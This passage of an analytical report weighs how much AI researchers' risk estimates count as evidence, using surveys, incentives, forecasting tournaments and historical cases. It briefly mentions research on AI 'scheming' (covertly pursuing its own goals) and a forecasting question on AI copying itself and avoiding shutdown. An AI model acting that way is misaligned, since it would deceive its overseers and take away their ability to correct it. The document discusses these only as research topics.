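Some people, however, go into AI development because they think it is dangerous. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how, in the early 2010s, people who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit found jobs at organisations such as DeepMind, where they could study alignment with more resources than at a university. In the UCL data, researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main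 worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those who worry and those who want speed may be different people, but both groups seem to start from the belief that very powerful AI is coming. We therefore can't assume that the staff of frontier developers are less worried than other researchers.

### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed those who planned to attend. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let them publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round.

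The summit's question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and other disasters. A bigger problem is how attendees were selected. One critic objected that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, gave them influential memos to read, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured certain views, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. The organisers had also warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated attention.

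People who doubt the risk claim have little reason to attend such a gathering, so the attendees would give high numbers whether or not the claim was true. The likelihood ratio of the 25% is therefore close to 1. The spread of the answers is a little more informative, because a quarter of the attendees gave 14% or less. Even people who devote their careers to these dangers often think humanity will probably be fine.

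Averaging the summit's result with ESPAI's does not reliably balance the worried against the unworried, because the average depends on how the groups are weighted. ESPAI's mean for 2024 was 18.3%, so giving the two groups equal weight produces 26%. Giving every person equal weight, and counting all 1,580 ESPAI respondents, produces 19%, because the summit had only 59 attendees, and neither weighting has a justification.

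The errors would also have to be equal and opposite to cancel out. If the summit's figure were 20 percentage points too high and ESPAI's 2 points too low, the equally weighted average would be 9 points too high. Both figures could also be too high if worried authors are more likely to answer ESPAI. In the student example, averaging 18% and 90% gives 54%, nearly twice the 30% the analyst wanted to recover. She could recover it from either field if she knew k, but she can't learn k from people who have already chosen. To learn k, somebody would have to question students before they specialise and then record which field they enter, including those who look into AI safety and decide against it.

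### What people gain from calm or concern

Employees of AI companies have a lot to lose if governments decide that their products are too dangerous. Many own shares, whose value depends on the company's growth. According to Transformer, OpenAI's median technical salary is about five times the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science. University researchers gain status when people admire AI. Even with no money at stake, hardly anyone wants to believe that their life's work could end in catastrophe.

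Companies can also influence what researchers say without changing what they believe. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Published work from such a company will understate its staff's concern.

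People can also have a financial incentive to be concerned about AI risk. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to transformative AI. Someone who runs such a group would risk losing funding by concluding that the danger was small. The article also accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", which means warning of catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first.

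Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls some of the pessimists about AI opportunists, chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He may be right about some of them. But Andreessen invests in AI and could lose money from regulation, so a reader who discounts the executives' warnings because of their financial interests has to discount his reassurance too.

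AI companies could profit from both advertising risks and hiding them. A general warning that AI might be catastrophic makes a company's technology sound powerful, while a specific finding that its current product misbehaves could drive customers away. Company warnings therefore deserve more weight when they are specific and embarrassing.

A financial motive makes people more likely to say something whether or not it is true, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 but doesn't make the statement false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive who profits from warnings would issue one 50% of the time if the risk claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. His warning has a ratio of 1.25 and raises an analyst's probability that the claim is true from 20% to 24%. Suppose also that a randomly chosen employee, who would lose money by speaking out, would give a warning 10%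 of the time if the claim is true and 4% if it is false. The employee's warning has a ratio of 2.5 and would raise the analyst's probability from 20% to 38%. The employee's silence would lower it only to 19%, because the analyst expected silence in either case.

The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher who says publicly that the risk is small. Few would say this unless they believed it, so the statement is better evidence of low risk than the same statement from an investor.

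### Testing for incentives

Some answers in the UCL survey went against the respondents' own interests. Among researchers in industry, 43% said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, a rule that would cost their employers a great deal. The share among academics was only slightly higher, at 47%. Two thirds of all respondents also thought that those who build an AI system should be responsible for its effects in the world. At least when answering a questionnaire, these researchers don't seem to adopt just the opinions that suit their employers or themselves.

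The summit's attendees gave a less clear example. On average they slightly favoured spending fewer resources on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, which is the best-known reason for funding their field. But they strongly favoured spending more on the danger of people using AI to seize power, so some of them may have been arguing for their own projects. Transformer is a better case, because it published an article criticising the network of people and organisations around its main funder, Coefficient Giving, and disclosed the funding there. Resignations can also be statements against interest, since people who resign usually give up pay.

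Present-day money cannot be the origin of the worry about AI, though it may explain why more people express it now. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance came nearer. There were no grants for AI safety then, and no AI companies that needed protection from start-ups. Donald Michie's respondents in 1973 had no such motives either.

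Some researchers were also calm about AI risk before the deep-learning boom. The AAAI panel of 2009 doubted that people would lose control of AI, and today's salaries can't explain that doubt because the panel met several years before the boom. But old opinions also predate most of the evidence, so they are more useful for tracing where an attitude came from than for judging whether it is right.

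In ESPAI's 2024 round, 26% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more. Marketing is a poor explanation for these answers, because a chief executive can gain from a headline, but a researcher who enters 25% in a confidential survey of 1,580 people gets no headline or grant for it. Confidentiality does not remove every incentive, however, because the wish to think well of one's work can influence what a person believes in private.

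If salaries and shareholdings suppressed concern, we would expect a smaller proportion of company researchers than university researchers to name existential risk as their main worry. If concern were mostly a sales technique, we might expect a larger one. Responsible AI UK reports that the proportion was consistent between the two groups, at around 3%. This counts against a large effect in either direction but can't exclude a modest one, because fewer than a quarter of the UCL respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and 3% of them is fewer than 30 people. Most company researchers also don't work for a frontier developer.

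On other questions, company researchers did differ from university researchers. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. About 2% of university researchers named environmental damage as their main worry, and almost no company researchers did. Both results fit the idea that people avoid seeing harm in their employer's business, but they could also arise because worried people prefer to work at universities.

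Company researchers also named hype more often, 7% against 4%. Some answers in this category fit a company's interests, because they were complaints that people see AI as evil, as in a science-fiction film. Complaining about hype otherwise goes against a company's interests, since hype helps it sell AI.

### Agreement from a few sources

Researchers with no financial motive may still agree because they all listened to the same people. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups, interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future, have merged into one AI safety community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined four activities that hold this community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

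They illustrate the process with an imaginary student. She worries about the ethics of her computer science degree, joins a student group, and reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She follows debates on online forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members post on the same forums.

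At each step she meets people who already accept the risk claim. By the time a journalist asks her opinion, she is an engineer at an AI company, and her former classmates may be lecturers or policy advisers. Ahmed and colleagues point out that members of the community have spread throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. If a company engineer, a professor and a government adviser all warn about AI, they could all be repeating arguments from the same book, even though they sound like independent witnesses.

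Shared funding and friendships add to this. In 2022 the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange collapsed, gave grants to many of the community's organisations, researchers and media projects. Transformer describes safety researchers who live with, date and work alongside one another in a few cities. It also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. The paper noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and compared them to the researchers who, fifty years ago, were too ready to see language in the behaviour of apes.

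Reading the same papers and going to the same conferences makes AI researchers' errors more correlated, so a thousand researchers may count as only a handful of independent people. The same is true of people who study the same disease, and it doesn't mean the community is wrong. Climate scientists have a similar problem with their models. They often treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence, but Pirtle (2010) objected that the significance of this agreement depends on how independent the models are, which nobody had properly evaluated.

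### The argument over social pressure

In one online debate among people who take AI risk seriously, a participant found it suspicious that people often raised their estimates of the risk after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers live. He also felt pressure from friends to treat a dispute about method as settled because a respected figure had written a blog post about it. He thought the post deserved some weight, but not enough to settle the dispute.

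Someone with a much higher estimate replied that there was some social pressure in the community, but less than the pressure in the opposite direction outside it. The idea of machines overthrowing humanity had sounded weird to him, and he had needed time and people to talk to before he could weigh the arguments properly. Both explanations predict that estimates will rise after a move to the Bay Area, because newcomers hear new arguments and make new friends at the same time. It would be more useful to know whether people lower their estimates when they move away, since they would lose the friends but keep the arguments.

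The two also disagreed about how much effort had gone into each side of the argument. The first thought that no community had worked as hard at finding arguments against the danger as this one had at finding arguments for it. The other answered that the field was old enough for both sides to have made their case, and that anyone could examine the arguments directly instead of wondering what had been missed. That advice is sensible, but anyone who follows it is no longer using researchers' attitudes as evidence.

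A third participant, who described himself as one step removed from the Bay Area, estimated about 5%. He found the arguments of well-informed people with high estimates persuasive, then lowered his own estimate because of worries like these. An analyst who counts his 5% alongside their estimates counts the same opinions twice. The third participant also said that such discounting gives people a reason to exaggerate, although another participant doubted that anyone did.

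Shared habits of reasoning can raise everyone's estimates. Katja Grace, who knows this community well, has suggested that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited. For example, if there is some pressure to build AI systems with goals, they assume that extremely goal-driven systems will appear very quickly. She called this a weak guess and possibly unfair. If she is right, asking more members of the community would not expose the mistake.

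### Inherited dismissal

Machine-learning researchers also pick up attitudes from one another. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Academics had some grounds for distrusting LessWrong. According to Transformer, the site, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, had endorsed several unsubstantiated claims about how AI systems would reason. Krueger has written that such claims lead established researchers to think its users are very sure of themselves and know very little. But if a thousand academics dismissed the risk claim because of LessWrong's reputation, they all had the same reason, and it concerned the people making the argument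 rather than the argument itself.

An analyst can find out how much of the dismissal was inherited by asking researchers where they got their reasons. If researchers at unconnected universities found the same flaw separately, their agreement is meaningful evidence. If they mostly mention what colleagues think, or the sort of person who believes in AI risk, their shared view should get only as much weight as the opinions of very few people. Gates's interviews suggest that the dismissal wasn't entirely inherited, since randomly chosen researchers came up with a range of relevant objections.

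The fashion now seems to be changing. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Some applicants have probably examined the arguments, and others are following the ambitious students around them. An analyst who gave less weight to the old dismissal because researchers had inherited it should also give less weight to some of the new enthusiasm.

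Technical training may give researchers only limited protection against untested assumptions. Fisher and Severini argue that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society differ mainly in their assumptions about history and technological change, such as whether progress will keep accelerating. AI researchers don't test these assumptions in their work and may have picked them up from popular books, as anyone else might.

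### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that people's confidence in a technology does not simply increase with how well they know it.

His best-known example is the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post on a reading group's blog, summarises the finding. People who helped produce the knowledge about accuracy were often less sure of it than people who relied on it second-hand. The missiles' opponents, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were the least sure of all. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and this dip is the certainty trough.

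The post also raises the good objection that Barry Goldwater, who attacked the missiles' reliability in his 1964 presidential campaign, differed from the engineers in his politics as well as his distance from the work. A single axis from "close" to "far" mixes the two. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, also found that the producers of knowledge were hard to separate from its users, and that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. Insiders may know best when they doubt their results, but their confidence may come from attachment to those results.

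O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the view that "distance lends enchantment", and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. That view would give us a reason to trust hesitant AI researchers over confident executives, investors and commentators, whether those people promise safety or predict doom.

Their published results don't establish this. The survey found a wide range of worries, but researchers can disagree with each other while each is quite certain of their own view. The team compared researchers with the British public, not with the executives, investors or officials who would be one step removed. On one question about training data, 25% of the public and only 5% of researchers answered "don't know". That fits a trough if the public is on its far side, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that people become surer as they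 learn more.

The team could test part of the idea with data it already has. Among its respondents, 75% said their jobs "mostly" involved AI and 20% said "somewhat". A quarter of all respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. If the trough exists among researchers, those whose jobs mostly involve AI should have chosen this middle answer more often than those whose jobs somewhat involve it. A better test would ask all respondents, as well as people who fund, sell or regulate AI, for a probability of catastrophe and a range around it.

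| Distortion | Likely direction | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection into AI development | Towards calm, except among people who join in order to make AI safe | Hardly anyone in the field expects AI to do no good; students who avoid the field are more worried than those who enter it |
| Selection into safety research and its events | Towards concern | Nobody gives a very low estimate; people who examined the arguments and lost interest are missing |
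| Salary, shares, status and pride in one's work | Towards calm, most of all in public | Company researchers are calmer than academics; unflattering results stay unpublished; people speak more freely after leaving |
| Grants, publicity and protection from competitors | Towards concern, most of all in public | Warnings stay general and accompany requests for money or for rules that rivals can't afford; concern shrinks in confidential answers |
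| Shared texts, funders and friends among the worried | Towards agreement, usually on a high estimate | People use the same examples and figures; estimates rise when people join the group and fall when they leave |
| Inherited dismissal in machine learning | Towards agreement, usually on a low estimate | People cite colleagues' opinions or the reputation of those who worry, and cannot say where the argument fails |
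| Distance from the technical work | Towards too much certainty, on either side | People one step removed give narrower ranges than the researchers they rely on |

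## Checking how well researchers have judged such questions before

An analyst can't easily tell from AI researchers' present answers whether selection, salaries or shared reading have misled them, but can check how the researchers' earlier judgements turned out. A doctor whose diagnoses keep proving right deserves some trust even if she owns shares in a drug company. The difficulty with AI risk is deciding which earlier judgements are similar enough to count.

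### Which expertise the question needs

The risk claim combines several questions, and different people know about each. Machine-learning researchers know most about how training shapes a system's behaviour. How soon AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous is a forecasting question that depends on investment and chip production as well as research. Whether a hostile system could defeat the people trying to stop it is partly a matter of computer security, biology and military strategy. Economists may be better than engineers at predicting how much control companies would hand to machines to save money. Nobody has seen a loss of control of this kind, so someone also has to judge how far past events are a guide.

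The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions with them. He also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading people in the field think of it. Many people are experts on AI risk in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet prove they are one in the stronger sense, because that would require knowing whose beliefs about the risk are true.

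### Goldman's five tests

Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople usually can't judge the technical premises of an argument, but Goldman thought they could learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, the first probably knows more. He warned that speed and polish are poor signs, since well-coached witnesses have both. For example, a layperson can apply this test to the dispute about whether we could always turn off a dangerous AI.

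Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. In Goldman's analysis, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

Someone who would repeat a colleague's opinion 80% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, adds no evidence by agreeing. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that judging by how many experts hold each view is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose her leader well, because if people with good judgement tend to follow leaders who are right, the number of such followers is some evidence for what the leader believes.

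Researchers' credentials are easy to check, but a prize for work on neural networks is awarded for skill at building them, and no institution certifies skill at foreseeing catastrophes. Researchers' interests are often easy to check too, and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But both camps in the dispute over AI risk have interests, so checking them gives little reason to trust one camp over the other.

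Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. His example was a prediction that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but on that day anyone there can check it by looking up. A layperson who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked the same way within a few years, so this test applies to part of the risk claim.

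### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams, explained their reasoning to each other in writing and revised their forecasts. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, on long-range questions it rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

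The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers discussing the announcement quoted figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore a poor measure of attitudes across the field, but the tournament is still useful for comparing people who know a subject with people who are good at forecasting.

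By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
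| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four results, so they are far from independent, and the evidence is closer to a single result favouring the experts by a ratio of two to four. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

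Forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both subjects, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their errors were smaller for AI but larger for climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

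Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports using a survey's median over any one researcher's number, at least on questions of this kind.

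None of this showed who was right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. But superforecasters did well on this measure mainly because they were good at predicting one another's forecasts, and they belong to a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

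### Why participants agreed about next year

The people most and least worried about AI disagreed sharply about 2100 but agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this a sign that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

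A worried forecaster could reply that her arguments are about machines that do not exist yet, so she has no reason to expect anything unusual in the next two years and makes the same short-term forecasts as everyone else. Sceptics who call a distant catastrophe almost impossible cannot be proved wrong soon either. We would expect the pattern Karger and colleagues found if the worried participants were rationalising, but also if the danger came from a later kind of AI.

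### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute tried to find out why sceptics of AI risk and people concerned about it disagreed. Eleven people from each side spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking to one another. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

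| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's odds on catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute these small changes to arguments they had heard.

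The participants put in a lot of time, and the institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well, so the usual explanations for disagreement don't fit well here. This comes close to showing that the sceptics had thought their doubts through. But one reader of the results objected that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's main point, that survival requires many things to go right and some of them seem unlikely.

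The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of others, such as large mammals on most continents. AI researchers do not learn from their work which starting point is better.

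Both groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds, so even people who had studied the arguments for weeks expected to be influenced by what others thought.

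Opponents often fail to converge in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The AI study had only 22 participants, too few to show how often such debates fail, but it is a reason to doubt that AI researchers would agree if they all read the arguments.

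### The record up to 2026

AI researchers have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, notes that ESPAI's date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better than people moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047. In the 2024 survey it moved to 2042.

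Repeated revisions in the same direction are a warning sign, given the conservation of expected evidence. They don't prove that researchers were careless, since each revision could have followed a new surprise. Changes in the wording of the questions also shift the forecast dates more than the revisions do.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks tend to measure tasks that are easy to score, so an expert could underestimate benchmark results and still be right about how fast AI changes the economy.

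The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from May and June of that year. The institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and asked separately about worlds with slow and rapid AI progress. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
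|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An analyst who believes that experts underestimate progress can use these answers to correct their estimate of the risk. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, expects slow progress otherwise. With the median answers, her estimate of the risk by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, her estimate rises to 6.8%. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 10%, so correcting her view of speed can't by itself make her think catastrophe is likely. Her answers also leave out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, which would count under the risk claim.

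The superforecasters on the panel sometimes saw more risk than the experts did. They put the chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 70%, while the experts said 62% and the public 35%. Forecasts like these will produce a record of judgements about harm as well as capabilities, although this harm is millions of times smaller than extinction.

The panel's record also depends heavily on how the questions were worded. The median expert expected the United States, Britain or the European Union to restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

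### From capabilities to catastrophe

Someone who predicted the mathematics results correctly has shown that she understands how fast AI improves. To estimate the risk, she also has to predict what goals advanced systems will have, whether safeguards will work, and how governments and companies will respond to early accidents. A person can be good at predicting AI progress and bad at predicting these other things. Two people can agree that AI will be extremely capable by 2040 and draw opposite conclusions about the risk, because one expects capable systems to resist control and the other expects them to help with safety research.

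Forecasters get better when they learn quickly that they were wrong. They can extend a trend in test scores and find out within a year whether it continued, but they have no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from. Sarma and colleagues complain that too few forecasts about general AI have resolved to check anyone's calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. There will never be enough resolved forecasts about extinction to check this.

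The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI to 2100, and the AI experts gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03. An analyst who had weighted both groups equally would then weight the superforecasters at 50.7% and the experts at 49.3%. After 78 years of waiting, we would know little more about which group judged better, and if humanity did not survive, it would be too late to use the information.

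The track record is still a reason to distrust a researcher who dismisses the risk claim only because they think powerful AI is far off, since researchers have recently overestimated how far off it is. It gives much less reason to distrust one who expects powerful AI soon and thinks we will be able to control it.

### Nuclear physics in 1933

Scientists in other fields have had to judge dangers from their own work, and the best-known case is often cited as a reason not to rely on experts who are unworried. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine".

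He had good evidence. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory with a beam of protons. Each split released much more energy than the proton had carried. But because nuclei repel protons, very few protons hit a nucleus, so the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Albert Einstein was also doubtful, and compared the method to shooting at birds in the dark in a place with few birds.

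Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in *The Times*, and it irritated him. By his own account, he thought of a way around the problem soon afterwards, while crossing a London street. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

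Szilard did not know which element would work, and other physicists showed little interest until 1939, when they learned that neutrons split uranium. Even then, as Szilard remembered it, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if they might die of it. Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than twelve years after the speech.

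Rutherford had thought his doubt through, and he was right about protons. But he wrongly inferred that no method would work because the known one had failed. AI researchers reason the same way if they conclude from the limits of today's language models that all future AI will be safe. Some historians suspect that Rutherford was less sure in private, because he reportedly advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on the subject. If so, his public remark was also a poor guide to his beliefs.

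Stuart Russell often tells this story when discussing AI, but it supports less than it may seem to. Rutherford was wrong about whether a technology would work, whereas most of the sceptics in the debate study did not dispute that AI would work. Szilard also had no experimental evidence for his idea in 1933, so a layperson could reasonably have sided with Rutherford, as long as she allowed some chance that he was wrong.

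### Recombinant DNA in 1974 and 1975

Molecular biologists may have made the opposite mistake. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

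In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. They acknowledged that they were worried about potential dangers and had little data on actual ones. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, which AAAI later chose for its panel on AI. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

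The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In mice, viral DNA inside bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. Specialists in infectious disease, who had played little part at the beginning, concluded in 1977 that the strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The authorities began relaxing the rules at the end of the decade, and many biologists came to think that they had overstated the hazards. James Watson said publicly that he regretted signing the 1974 letter.

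These scientists were warning against their own interests by asking one another to stop promising research. They were sincere and knew DNA well, but the danger still seems to have been much smaller than they feared. People can sincerely believe in a danger for little more reason than that nobody has ruled it out. The biologists also needed expertise from another field to judge how bacteria spread, just as AI researchers may need it to judge whether a machine could take control.

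Defenders of the moratorium can argue that it did little harm, since it delayed some experiments for months and the concern behind it prompted the tests that later justified relaxing the rules. But the precautions can't explain all of the safety, because laboratories used the technique on a far larger scale after the rules were relaxed, without causing the epidemics people had feared. The Asilomar meeting set aside deliberate biological weapons, so its outcome is no evidence that fears about them were exaggerated.

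### Why the two cases give no error rate

Correct judgements are less memorable than glaring mistakes or unusual decisions. People remember Rutherford's remark because it was so wrong, and Asilomar because scientists rarely stop their own work. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe's calculations convinced their colleagues that it would not. That case is famous only because the stakes were so high. Popular histories leave out the many smaller fears that specialists correctly dismissed.

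Measuring how reliable a field's concern is would require a list of hazards that specialists assessed before the evidence came in, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Suppose the list had 100 hazards, of which 20 proved real, and specialists had worried about 12 of the real ones and 16 of the other 80. Their concern would have a likelihood ratio of (12/20)/(16/80) = 3, and their indifference a ratio of (8/20)/(64/80) = 0.5. The list would still contain eight real hazards that specialists hadn't worried about, as in Rutherford's case, and sixteen false alarms, as at Asilomar. If specialists had instead worried at random about half of the hazards in each group, both ratios would be 1, and the list would contain ten of the first kind and forty of the second. Either kind of anecdote can therefore occur whether or not a field's attitudes are useful evidence.

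## How framing and teaching change what researchers attend to

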